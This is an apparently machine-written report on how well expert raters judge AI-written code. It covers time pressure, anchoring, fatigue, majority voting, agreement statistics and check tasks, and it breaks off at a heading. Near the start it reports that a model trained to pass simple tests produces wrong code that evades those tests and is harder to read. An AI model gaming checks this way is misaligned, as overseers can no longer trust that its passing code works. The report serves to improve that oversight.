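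Two quick checks make up for each other's gaps only if they catch different faults. Suppose simple tests catch 60 of 100 faulty programs and a search for familiar mistakes catches 50. If the two are unrelated, only 20 faulty programs get past both. If the search finds only programs that the tests also catch, 40 do. Training a model to pass simple tests makes the overlap worse, because the programs that remain wrong are the ones those tests can't expose. Wen and colleagues found that their trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for, so both checks became less useful.

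The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely more on their tests, which the programs passed. In one example, both versions of the model gave a wrong solution. The earlier version's solution passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later version's only 26.8%, yet the students could find the fault more easily in the earlier one because it was in a short function of its own.

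The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with the simple two-test stand-in for correctness (0.59) than with correctness itself (0.49). Different students' verdicts correlated with each other only slightly more strongly, at 0.63. Agreement between raters can therefore mean that they ran similar tests.

A hurried rater who tried only an allowed file and an obviously forbidden one would also miss the flaw in the "/safedir" function. An expert who has seen that flaw before might think within a minute to try a directory with a similar name. But experts also save time by reading selectively. In the 2023 eye-tracking study of programmers, the better participants skipped more of the code. This works when faults are in the usual places, but it could cause an expert to miss the unusual faults that remain after training has removed the usual ones.

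### What happens when reviewers slow down or speed up

Reviewers generally find more faults when they read more slowly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had recorded their work in detail and reviewed their own code. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the faults, even after the analysis allowed for differences in the developers' ability. Code reviews at a recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the faults.

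At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer gets through about 33 lines in ten minutes and would need 42 minutes for the 140-line holiday program that Braz and colleagues used. These developers were reviewing code they had just written, and a rater who has never seen the code may need longer. The study is also observational, so it can't fully separate the effect of speed from that of care. Still, its results agree with the experiment by Baum and colleagues, in which review time predicted the number of faults found better than experience did.

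Time pressure looks more favourable in a controlled experiment by Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), *Time Pressure*, in which 54 people reviewed software requirements and wrote test cases. Time pressure raised efficiency, or work done per unit of time, by 0.65 standard deviations in the reviews and 1.28 in the test writing. It did not significantly reduce effectiveness or increase frustration, and the researchers found no sign that a person's knowledge changed the effect. They suggest that moderate pressure for limited periods could suit well-structured, straightforward tasks.

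Some rating tasks fit that description. Checking whether a short function follows a clear instruction may take five minutes with a deadline and ten without one, with the same result. Looking for an unknown security hole is much less structured. The experiment can't rule out a modest loss of effectiveness under time pressure. It also involved reviewing requirements, which is different from reviewing code.

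Several hurried people may also find more defects than one unhurried person does. *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) describes an experiment with 130 students, some of whom had two hours to test a program while others had as long as they wanted. Five students with the time limit, working ten hours in total, found 71% more defects than one student who spent 9.9 hours without a limit. Adding testers also produces more duplicate and invalid reports, which somebody has to sort out.

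Short reviews by several people make more sense for critiques than for preference labels. An AI developer can combine five critiques into one list, so a fault that only one person notices still counts. With preference labels, the majority usually wins, so the one rater who noticed the fault is outvoted.

In *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing*, Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) asked 42 graduate students to design tests and put one group under time pressure. The students wrote far more tests to confirm that the software did what its specification described than to find out whether it could fail, and time pressure made no significant difference to this habit. The simple tests in the study by Wen and colleagues may therefore be due as much to how people normally test as to the ten-minute limit. A vendor that doubled the limit without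 asking for harder tests might gain little.

### Confidence outside one's field

Raters who don't understand a piece of code often can't ask a colleague who does, as a developer at a software company usually can. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* tell contributors to work alone, without other people's help, automation or "third-party materials or tools", unless an administrator requires them. Taken literally, this rules out consulting a library's manual, although individual projects may be more flexible. OpenAI's contractors had more freedom, but they rarely turned down a task.

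Raters also have financial reasons not to decline tasks. A rater paid per task earns nothing for declining a program outside their field, and may have to wait for the next one. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for work, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time.

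Expertise reduces this problem within a rater's own field, because an expert is more likely to notice what they don't know. Outside that field, expertise may make the problem worse. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various terms, some of them invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim that they knew invented financial terms. Making people feel like experts also led them to claim more knowledge of invented terms.

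The study did not involve programmers, but it suggests a risk for vendors that call raters "experts" and then move them between projects. A web developer with 15 years of experience may be less willing than a junior to admit that they can't judge a program that manages memory by hand. Adding a clear "outside my field" option to the form, and paying raters the same for choosing it as for a short review, would at least remove the financial reason to guess.

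### Style taken for correctness

A confident explanation and tidy code can make a wrong answer look right. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with human answers. About half of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. In a smaller test, 12 programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, partly because the answers were thorough and well written. They overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but the answers that contain mistakes are just as polished.

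Untidy code can also mislead. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students relied more on simple tests when programs were harder to read. So a rater can approve one wrong program because it looks professional and another because its logic is too tangled to follow. A rule that favours readable code would help with the second program but might make raters more likely to approve the first.

Expertise probably helps if the rater uses it to follow the code's logic. An experienced developer knows that comments and good variable names don't make a calculation correct. But years of code review also train people to notice style, and style is the quickest thing to comment on when time is short.

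### Anchoring on a suggested critique

Vendors can save time by giving raters a model-written critique to start from, but this risks anchoring, in which the first suggestion a person sees influences their judgement too much. OpenAI's contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, which would be a problem only if the model had missed something.

Expert reviewers show a similar pattern. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded 29 experts reviewing programs with and without a review from a language model. When they had the model's review, even these experts concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

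Suggestions don't always narrow a reviewer's attention. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers review code and showed some of them an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. Developers who saw a comment about a kind of bug that reviewers don't usually consider were more likely to find another bug of that kind, and no less likely to find other kinds.

The two results may differ because of what the reviewers saw. One comment from a colleague reminds the reader of something to check, while a full review can look so complete that the reader just approves it. If so, a vendor could reduce anchoring by having raters write down their own findings before they see the model's. This would take longer, and raters with a tight time limit might write very little in the first step.

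### Fatigue

Many raters are already tired when they start work. Bianet describes full-time employees who do AI training in their off-hours, and 55% of workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had at least one other job. Dzieza describes workers who swapped tips on staying awake because they didn't know how long the tasks would last.

The evidence on how tiredness affects code is modest. D'Amico and Horn, in *Human factors that influence secure software development* (2018), compared developers' timesheets at one company with warnings from static analysers. Code had slightly more warnings if its author had worked longer hours in the previous week (a correlation of 0.19) or had divided the time among more projects or activities (0.17). Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Long weeks may also lead to larger changes, which would produce more warnings even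 if the developer were well rested.

D'Amico and Horn found no consistent link between the time of day and the number of warnings. But in Chromium, files with a known vulnerability had received more of their changes late at night, in the early hours or in the early afternoon. These results are about writing code, which may be more or less tiring than reviewing it.

Experience might help tired raters a little, since familiar checks take less effort. But experienced engineers are more likely to have a demanding day job, so a vendor that requires raters to be currently employed at a well-known company may get many of its reviews from people at the end of a long day. Vendors already record when people work, so they could compare accuracy on check tasks in the first and fifth hours of a session.

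### Handing the judgement to a chatbot

Time pressure makes it more tempting to use AI when the rules forbid it. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. After her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human. She was creating tasks, not judging code, but a rater could produce a critique the same way.

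In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to summarise texts. The study was small and did not involve expert coders. But programmers now routinely use AI assistants, so using one for a rating task may seem less like cheating to them than it did to those workers.

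A chatbot's verdict may be more accurate than a hurried rater's. In 2024, OpenAI's critic study found that ordinary ChatGPT caught more seeded bugs than its contractors. But raters who rely on a chatbot no longer judge independently. If three of five raters paste the same two programs into the same chatbot, the majority may reflect one opinion counted three times. Their agreement will look excellent, and a vendor that ranks raters by agreement could promote all three.

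An expert is better able to notice when the chatbot is wrong, but has to do part of the review to notice it. This could work well if the expert has an hour, but in ten minutes they may only have time to judge whether the answer sounds plausible. In that case, the expert's credentials mainly make the chatbot's verdict look more trustworthy to the client.

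## When expert raters disagree, is it error or taste?

Some disagreements come from error and others from taste. If two raters disagree about whether a program works, or whether an attacker could exploit it, at least one of them is wrong, and it is possible to check which. Both may be right if they disagree about how many comments the program needs. A majority vote is a sensible way to settle matters of taste, but it can overrule the few raters who notice a hidden flaw, and clients pay experts to find such flaws.

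### Two questions in one verdict

Suppose one rater prefers the tidy, well-commented "/safedir" function and another prefers the longer one that follows links first. A preference form records this as a single disagreement, but it involves two questions: whether the function lets "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" through, which anyone can settle by running it, and whether the extra comments are worth the space, which no test can settle.

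Real reviews mix these questions too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review code changes without knowing who wrote them. The changes included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these fixes, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to acceptable. METR takes this as a sign that personal judgement affects the final decision. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, so some rejections may have had other causes.

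METR used a form to collect the main reason for each rejection: the change didn't work, it broke other code, or the code quality was poor. A vendor could easily do the same, and would then know which disagreements to investigate and which to treat as differences in taste.

### A statistic for agreement

Raters who nearly always say "sound" will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The disagreement expected by chance is what we would see if we paired all the verdicts at random.

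In this invented example, two raters check 100 programs and agree on 90 of them.

| | Faults are common | Faults are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "sound" | 45 | 88 |
| Both say "faulty" | 45 | 2 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 50% | 13% |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Alpha is much lower when faults are rare, an effect that *AgentStripes* (2026) also mentions. Security flaws are rare in most samples of code, which partly explains a low alpha for security ratings. But the low figure also reflects real disagreement. In the right-hand column, the raters agreed on only two of the 12 programs that at least one of them called faulty.

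*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds from Krippendorff that class an alpha below 0.66 as poor and one of 0.80 or more as substantial.

### Experts also disagree about facts

Programmers tend to agree more on concrete questions. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, compared human ratings from several earlier studies. Agreement (average alpha) was 0.83 for whether two functions had the same goal and 0.80 for whether a code change had dealt with a static analyser warning, but only 0.24 for whether a code summary was concise.

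However, alpha was also only 0.38 for whether a summary was accurate, which sounds like a factual question. In one case, a function printed a message when it received a file's status, but its summary was only "called when file status information has been received". One rater agreed that this was accurate, one disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Nothing in the summary is false, but it leaves out what the function does, so raters could disagree about its accuracy depending on how strict they are. Clearer instructions would probably help more here than better-qualified raters.

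Experienced developers also disagreed a great deal about the coding tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for testing AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers checked whether each problem description was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Oliva and colleagues used the published ratings to calculate an alpha of 0.41 for the tests. They report both 0.21 and 0.24 for clarity.

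Oliva and colleagues then tried the same kind of work themselves. Their seven raters were software engineering researchers with doctorates or at a similar level, and all had at least three years of professional experience. They spent about 882 hours on 840 tasks and met weekly to discuss disagreements, but alpha stayed below 0.67 every week. Agreement about the tests was highest in a week with many tasks from a project they had already studied, and lowest when they worked on one they didn't understand well. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from missing knowledge of the project, which a degree or a few more years of experience would not supply.

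Raters may agree more when they can run the code. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years of experience ran pairs of AI-written programs and agreed on which they preferred 83.2% of the time. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of them agreed 48% to 75% of the time. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, and sorting into three groups leaves more room for disagreement. McAleese and colleagues' contractors also agreed more when they had a known bug to check a critique against.

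Expertise may increase agreement mainly on easy cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) concerns labels for texts, not code. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on easy texts, which language models labelled consistently, but only 60% on texts that the models labelled inconsistently. Crowd workers agreed less often than experts on the easy texts.

### What 73 programmers preferred

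The most detailed recent study of taste in code is *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, by Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026). They hired 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering through Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. To qualify, applicants had to correctly identify, for all eight pairs of programs they were shown, which program had more comments, was more modular (divided into more separate functions) or was more computationally complex.

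The participants then rated 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with three people rating each pair. The two programs solved the same problem but differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Ratings ran from 0, a strong preference for program A, to 5, a strong preference for program B. Two people choosing numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 points on average.

| What differed between the programs | Average difference between two raters |
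|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

On commenting, the experts differed about as much as random numbers would. The form showed which program had more comments, so they didn't disagree because they missed them. Two groups with firm but opposite views could produce an equally large gap, so the figure doesn't mean that they answered at random. But some of the differences probably came from carelessness, because the experts were expected to rate about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds. Asking them to rate some pairs again would show how stable their preferences were.

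The complexity ratings show how fact and taste combine. The two programs in one pair computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers in different ways. Two raters preferred the simpler program. The third slightly preferred the more efficient one because the simpler one would take too many steps with large inputs. Anyone can measure which program is faster, but whether the difference matters depends on how people will use the program, which the raters didn't know.

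Mokhova and colleagues recorded years of experience only for a separate group of 25 developers, who answered a survey about coding habits, so the study can't show whether senior engineers share a taste that juniors lack. It does show that people with the same kind of degree who passed the same test can still want very different code. The 25 developers said that such choices depend partly on the project, so a vendor could probably reduce disagreement by telling raters who will maintain the code and what it is for.

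The experts' ratings also differed from those of AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.49 points from the experts' average rating, and a version of GPT-5 was 1.85 points away. These figures don't show that Claude agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another, because a model can score well by staying near the middle. If three people answer 0, 2 and 5, they differ from each other by 3.3 points on average, but a model that answers 2 is only 0.3 points from their average.

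He, Shan and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They remove each person from the panel in turn, measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others, and compare this with the model's agreement with the panel. On ratings of code summaries, code readability and descriptions of code changes, the best models from the original studies agreed with the panel less well overall than a person did. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. Panel members often disagreed with each other. Among nine students who rated the readability of Java code, alpha was only 0.23.

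### What a majority vote keeps and discards

Suppose three raters judge a program independently, and each is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance that the majority is right, 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.80, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

By the same formula, a majority is less likely to be right than a single rater when p is below one half. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers without a security instruction had a 12% chance of spotting a given flaw. If three such reviewers work independently, a majority will report the flaw 4% of the time, and at least one will report it 32% of the time (1 − 0.88³). The table adds an invented 5% chance that a rater wrongly reports a fault in a sound program.

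| Rule | Reports an obvious fault | Reports a hidden flaw | Wrongly reports a sound program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 80% | 12% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 32% | 14% |

Adding an expert to the panel helps little if the majority still decides. Suppose one of the three raters is a specialist who finds 60% of hidden flaws, while the other two find 12% each. The majority will report only 14% of the flaws, because at least one colleague must also find any flaw the specialist finds. The client would do much better to ask the specialist alone, and would catch 69% by acting on every flaw that any of the three reports.

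Acting on every report produces many false alarms. If three ordinary raters review 1,000 programs, 50 of which have a hidden flaw, a majority vote would flag 2 of the flawed programs and 7 sound ones. Acting on any single report would flag 16 flawed programs and 135 sound ones. Somebody has to check those reports before they go into the training data.

Checking a report is usually much easier than finding the flaw. A rater who reports the hole in the "/safedir" function can supply the path that gets through, and a colleague with no security background can try it, so raters don't need to vote. Dropping cases on which raters conflict, as Liu and colleagues did with some pairs in CodePrefBench, is risky here because the one person who objected may have found a real flaw.

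When OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench, three developers checked each task, and OpenAI removed it if any one of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks, including some that were probably fine. OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained. Discarding tasks this way would be much more expensive for a vendor that pays experts to write them.

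Even this strict rule missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 tasks in the cleaned-up set. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen these 138 because one of its models often failed them, so the share in the full set could be much lower. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the 500, and three experts had passed each of them.

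OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of a different set, in which five engineers reviewed each suspect task. They formed their own views before looking at an AI system's analysis, then sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. This takes more work than counting votes, but an objection gets considered even if only one engineer raises it.

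### When experts miss the same things

These calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, the best-known result in favour of majority voting, also depends on assumptions about independence and competence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). But experts with similar training may look for the same warning signs and overlook the same faults.

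Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of why judges agree. In their model, agreement depended most on how closely the judges' cues were related. In code review, clear names, plenty of comments and passing tests often go together. Three reviewers who each rely on a different one of these signs may therefore approve the same bad program.

One of the SWE-bench tasks may be an example. It had a test that required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. The three developers who checked the task could see the original solution, which used that name, so they may all have found the test natural.

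Shared errors reduce the benefit of extra raters under either rule. Suppose the three raters effectively share one opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise. A majority would then judge the obvious faults correctly about 85% of the time instead of 90%, and at least one rater would report the hidden flaw 22% of the time instead of 32%.

Vendors have reason to be careful about hiring all their raters from the same few companies. Three engineers from one employer may all be excellent and still miss the same things, while a web developer, a security tester and a database engineer will probably miss different ones. Too much variety is also a problem, since a reviewer who knows nothing about the code adds mostly noise.

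### Scoring raters by agreement

A vendor that ranks raters by how often they agree with colleagues can penalise the raters it most wants to keep. If a specialist finds 60% of hidden flaws and two colleagues each find 12%, both colleagues will miss 77% of the flaws the specialist finds. On the flawed programs, the specialist will agree with a given colleague only 42% of the time, while someone who approves every program without reading it will agree 88% of the time.

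If only one program in 20 has a hidden flaw, spotting flaws that other raters miss lowers the specialist's overall agreement by about two percentage points. That may not matter when a vendor uses agreement as a cheap way to find people who click at random, but it could matter when the vendor is choosing reviewers from a group of good raters with similar scores. Raters who know how the score works also have a reason not to report a flaw they expect others to miss.

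Agreement can also be a poor guide to quality when there is no hidden flaw. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared labels that people and language models had given to texts, without knowing who had chosen each label. The level of agreement between people and models on a label did not predict whose use of it the expert preferred. People mostly left out one label where the models applied it, and the expert usually sided with the models.

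METR instead gave its maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. A reviewer who disagrees with everyone can still do well by giving a convincing reason. This depends on peers recognising a good reason, so it works best when the reviewer includes a test that the peers can run.

On matters of taste, a low agreement score may only mean that a rater has unusual preferences. Removing the raters who dislike heavy commenting would raise the vendor's agreement figures without making any label more accurate, and the model would learn to write more comments. A client whose product is for senior engineers might still want their preferences, but it would be paying for that group's taste rather than for fewer mistakes.

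## What identifies a good rater better than a CV does?

Work samples and tests of job knowledge predict performance better than years of experience do, though neither is very accurate. Recording how often a rater finds faults the vendor already knows about is more direct, but it takes many hours of paid work per person. Telling raters what to look for can improve reviews more than choosing different raters, and it costs far less.

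### What hiring research found

In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) combined 81 samples of workers to see whether the experience people bring to a new employer predicts how well they do there. The correlation with job performance was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they counted only experience relevant to the new job, it was 0.07.

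Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job. This could matter for contract raters, who may start on an unfamiliar project every few weeks, but the finding comes from only a few studies.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare years of experience with other ways of choosing people. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers in the same way. A work sample is a piece of the job. The third column gives a low but plausible value, which the correlation should exceed in about nine settings out of ten. The last column converts the average correlation r into the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants is also the better worker. The formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that scores and performance follow bell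 curves.

| Way of choosing | Average correlation with job performance | Low but plausible value | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

Choosing the more experienced of two applicants is therefore barely better than tossing a coin, though even a structured interview picks the wrong person more than a third of the time. A better method helps more when there are many applicants. If a vendor hired the top tenth of a large pool by years of experience, its average hire would perform at about the 55th percentile of the pool, compared with about the 72nd if it used a work sample.

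These figures cover many kinds of job, but not code rating. Sackett and colleagues also don't yet have enough evidence on newer methods, such as recorded video interviews and software that scores written answers, so a vendor can't assume that an interview with an AI is as good as a structured interview with a person.

A 1998 summary gave higher correlations, including 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for structured interviews. The figure for work samples fell because newer studies found a weaker link, while the one for structured interviews fell mainly because a statistical adjustment changed. Employers have already turned away weak applicants, so their staff vary less than the applicants did, which makes any test look less useful. Researchers adjusted for this, but Sackett and colleagues argue that they often adjusted far too much. If a vendor compared its raters' CVs with their accuracy,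 CVs would also look less useful than they are, because the vendor has already turned away the applicants with the weakest ones.

### Tests of programming skill

In 2014, Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå published a test that measures programming skill by having people write code. They tried it on 65 professionals from eight countries, who spent two days working through 19 tasks in Java. The researchers scored the results with the Rasch model, which puts a person's skill and a task's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty)), the same curve that reward models use to compare two answers. A developer whose skill equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose skill is a point higher has a 73% chance. Because the Rasch model accounts for difficulty, it can compare people who attempted different tasks.

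Scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.15 with total years of programming. In *Do you really code?*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) found that the link was strongest in the first year of experience and disappeared after about four. Dieste and colleagues found the same pattern of early gains.

*Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill* (Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, 2019) later used a shorter version to test 104 Java developers from two companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. The developers completed five small tasks, including fixing a bug and writing unit tests. The table shows how well other information about the developers predicted their scores.

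| Information about the developer | Correlation with test score | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Company grade (junior, intermediate or senior) | 0.14 | 57% |
| Years as a software developer | 0.28 | 60% |
| Years of Java | 0.31 | 62% |
| Own rating of general programming skill | 0.29 | 65% |

The company grade was the weakest guide, although each step up in grade raised pay by about 20%. The developers' self-ratings were a slightly better guide than their years of experience, but these developers had little reason to exaggerate, unlike an applicant for a $100-an-hour contract.

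The results offer some support for treating the employer as a credential. Juniors at one company had a median score of −0.02, almost as high as the 0.12 median for seniors at the other. But each company chose which developers to send, and two companies are too few to show that a famous employer's name is worth paying for.

The developers estimated how long each task would take before starting, and the best predictor of skill was their estimate for one task that came with 37 files of code and looked much harder than it was. Skilled developers tended to notice this and gave lower estimates. Of any two developers, the one with the lower estimate was the more skilled 70% of the time. A vendor could ask for such an estimate in a few minutes, although applicants would soon learn to give low numbers.

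Jørgensen and Bergersen had a financial interest in the company that owns the test, but an engineer there produced the scores automatically, without seeing the developers' backgrounds, which reduces the risk of biased scoring. A more basic limitation is that all five tasks involved writing or changing code. Nobody has shown that a high score on this test predicts how many faults a person finds in a program written by a chatbot.

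Other quick measures may be worth trying. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, the number of programming languages a person knew correlated at 0.42 with how well they understood programs, compared with 0.15 for years of programming. The study had 37 participants and compared many measures, so the 0.42 could easily be too high. Professionals' answers to questions about learning, mentoring and code review also correlated moderately with their performance, which fits the evidence that current review practice matters.

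A test score is not necessarily a better guide than a CV. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* describes a programmer aptitude test that IBM used in the 1960s, which consisted of number series, shape puzzles and arithmetic problems, with nothing about programming. The paper also cites research that found little correlation between test grades and performance at work.

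### Check tasks and their cost

A check task is a task with a known answer that a vendor mixes into ordinary work to measure a rater's accuracy. For code, the vendor can put a bug into a program and see whether the rater reports it. This measures the skill the client is paying for. Check tasks continue after hiring, so they can also reveal that a rater has become careless or handed the account to somebody else.

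Measuring skill this way takes many tasks because luck has a large effect on short tests. Suppose a vendor wants to distinguish raters who catch 80% of bugs from raters who catch 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a 60% rater and a 20% chance of failing an 80% rater. On a bell curve, 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances from the middle that leave 5% and 20% in one tail. The number of check tasks needed, with one bug in each, is approximately:

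n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 33

The pass mark would be 25 bugs out of 33. OpenAI's contractors took a median of 50 minutes to write a critique, and at that rate the test would take about 27 hours. At $70 an hour, the vendor would pay each rater about $1,900 for work that adds nothing to the training data, and would also have to pay someone to create the bugs.

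Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Distinguishing a rater with an 80% detection rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 119 tasks, or 99 hours. These numbers cover only the detection rate, so the vendor also needs to test raters on some sound programs to count false alarms.

Spreading the checks through ordinary work makes them less obvious, but assessing a rater then takes longer. If one task in ten is a check, a rater has to complete 330 tasks, or 275 hours of work, before the vendor has 33 results, and many projects end sooner than that.

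Reading a CV takes only a few minutes, which helps explain why vendors fall back on credentials. But 27 hours of testing is only about 5% of the time a rater works if they stay for 500 hours. Thorough testing therefore makes more sense for long-term raters, especially those who review other people's work.

### Cheaper ways to check

Shorter tasks reduce the cost most. The Amazon developers took an average of 6.8 minutes to choose the correct one of two programs, so 33 such choices would take under four hours. If automatic tests have already shown which program is correct, the vendor doesn't need an expert to supply the answer. But these choices don't test whether a rater can find and explain a fault.

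A vendor can also stop testing early when the answer is clear. A sequential test, which updates the odds after every task, would achieve the same error rates with an average of about 13 tasks for a 60% rater and 21 for an 80% rater. Putting several bugs in each program would also help, although a good rater might then miss several at once because one program is hard to read.

Choosing faults that good raters find far more often than ordinary raters may work better still, since a bug that nearly everyone finds does little to help the vendor tell them apart. Suppose an ordinary reviewer spots 12% of security flaws, as in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, and a specialist spots 60%. With six check tasks and a pass mark of three, the specialist would pass 82% of the time and the ordinary reviewer less than 3% of the time. At 50 minutes per task, the test would take five hours.

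Very short tests are better at excluding people who guess than at ranking experts. Mokhova and colleagues required a perfect score on eight pairs of programs. Someone guessing between two options would pass once in 256 attempts on average, but a rater who is right 90% of the time would have only a 43% chance of passing.

### How raters recognise check tasks

Check tasks work only if raters treat them like any other task. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) explains why this is hard to achieve. Each check is expensive to create, so a vendor wants to reuse it with many raters. An ordinary program might go to three raters while a check goes to 50, so raters who compare their tasks can identify the checks by how often they recur.

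To show how easy this is, Checco and colleagues designed a browser add-on that workers could share. It makes a digital fingerprint of each task and sends it to a server, which counts how often the task has appeared. Once the counts form two distinct groups, the add-on marks the tasks in the more frequent group as likely checks. It matches fingerprints that are similar but not identical, so it can also recognise checks that software has varied slightly.

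In the experiment, workers who used the add-on spent more time on the marked tasks without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This is reassuring, but the tasks were small online jobs. A programmer with a 50-minute review to finish and a tight limit on paid time would gain more by putting less effort into everything that isn't a check.

Experienced raters might not need an add-on. Bugs that people insert differ from those that models make, so a rater who has seen a few dozen inserted bugs may learn to recognize them. A vendor could avoid this by using real model mistakes that later tests or reviews exposed, and by retiring each check after a few uses. Both steps would raise the cost again.

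### Changing the task

A vendor can also improve feedback by giving its current raters a better task. Telling them what kind of fault to look for has the strongest experimental support. Braz and colleagues randomly assigned instructions to reviewers and found that asking them to look for security flaws raised detection from 12% to 54%.

A rough calculation suggests that it would be hard to match this by selection. Suppose a vendor tested a large pool with a work sample, hired the top tenth, and gave them no security instruction. If the work sample predicted security reviewing as well as work samples predict performance in other jobs, detection would rise from 12% to about 28%. The vendor would have to test ten people for each one it hired, while the instruction takes one sentence. The vendor could also do both, but somebody has to know which kinds of fault are likely to write the instruction.

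Matching raters to libraries they know would plausibly improve their feedback, but no similar experiment has tested this. The studies by McAleese and colleagues and by Dieste and colleagues suggest that it helps, but they did not randomly assign people to familiar and unfamiliar tools.

Vendors could at least measure familiarity cheaply. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020) describes a test of nine multiple-choice questions about the technologies in its programming tasks, each with an "I do not know" option. Participants had up to 20 years of industry experience, and their scores ranged from one to eight. A vendor could give a similar test before each project. It would be a job knowledge test, the second-best method in the comparison by Sackett and colleagues.

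The evidence for allowing more time is mixed. Slower reviewers find more faults, but Mäntylä and colleagues found no significant loss under time pressure in a controlled experiment. Extra time probably helps most when a rater has a specific use for it, such as trying harder tests.

The students in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code but still missed many faults because their tests were too simple. Vendors could easily test whether running the code improves feedback by giving the same programs to raters who can run them and raters who can't.

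### Credentials as a first filter

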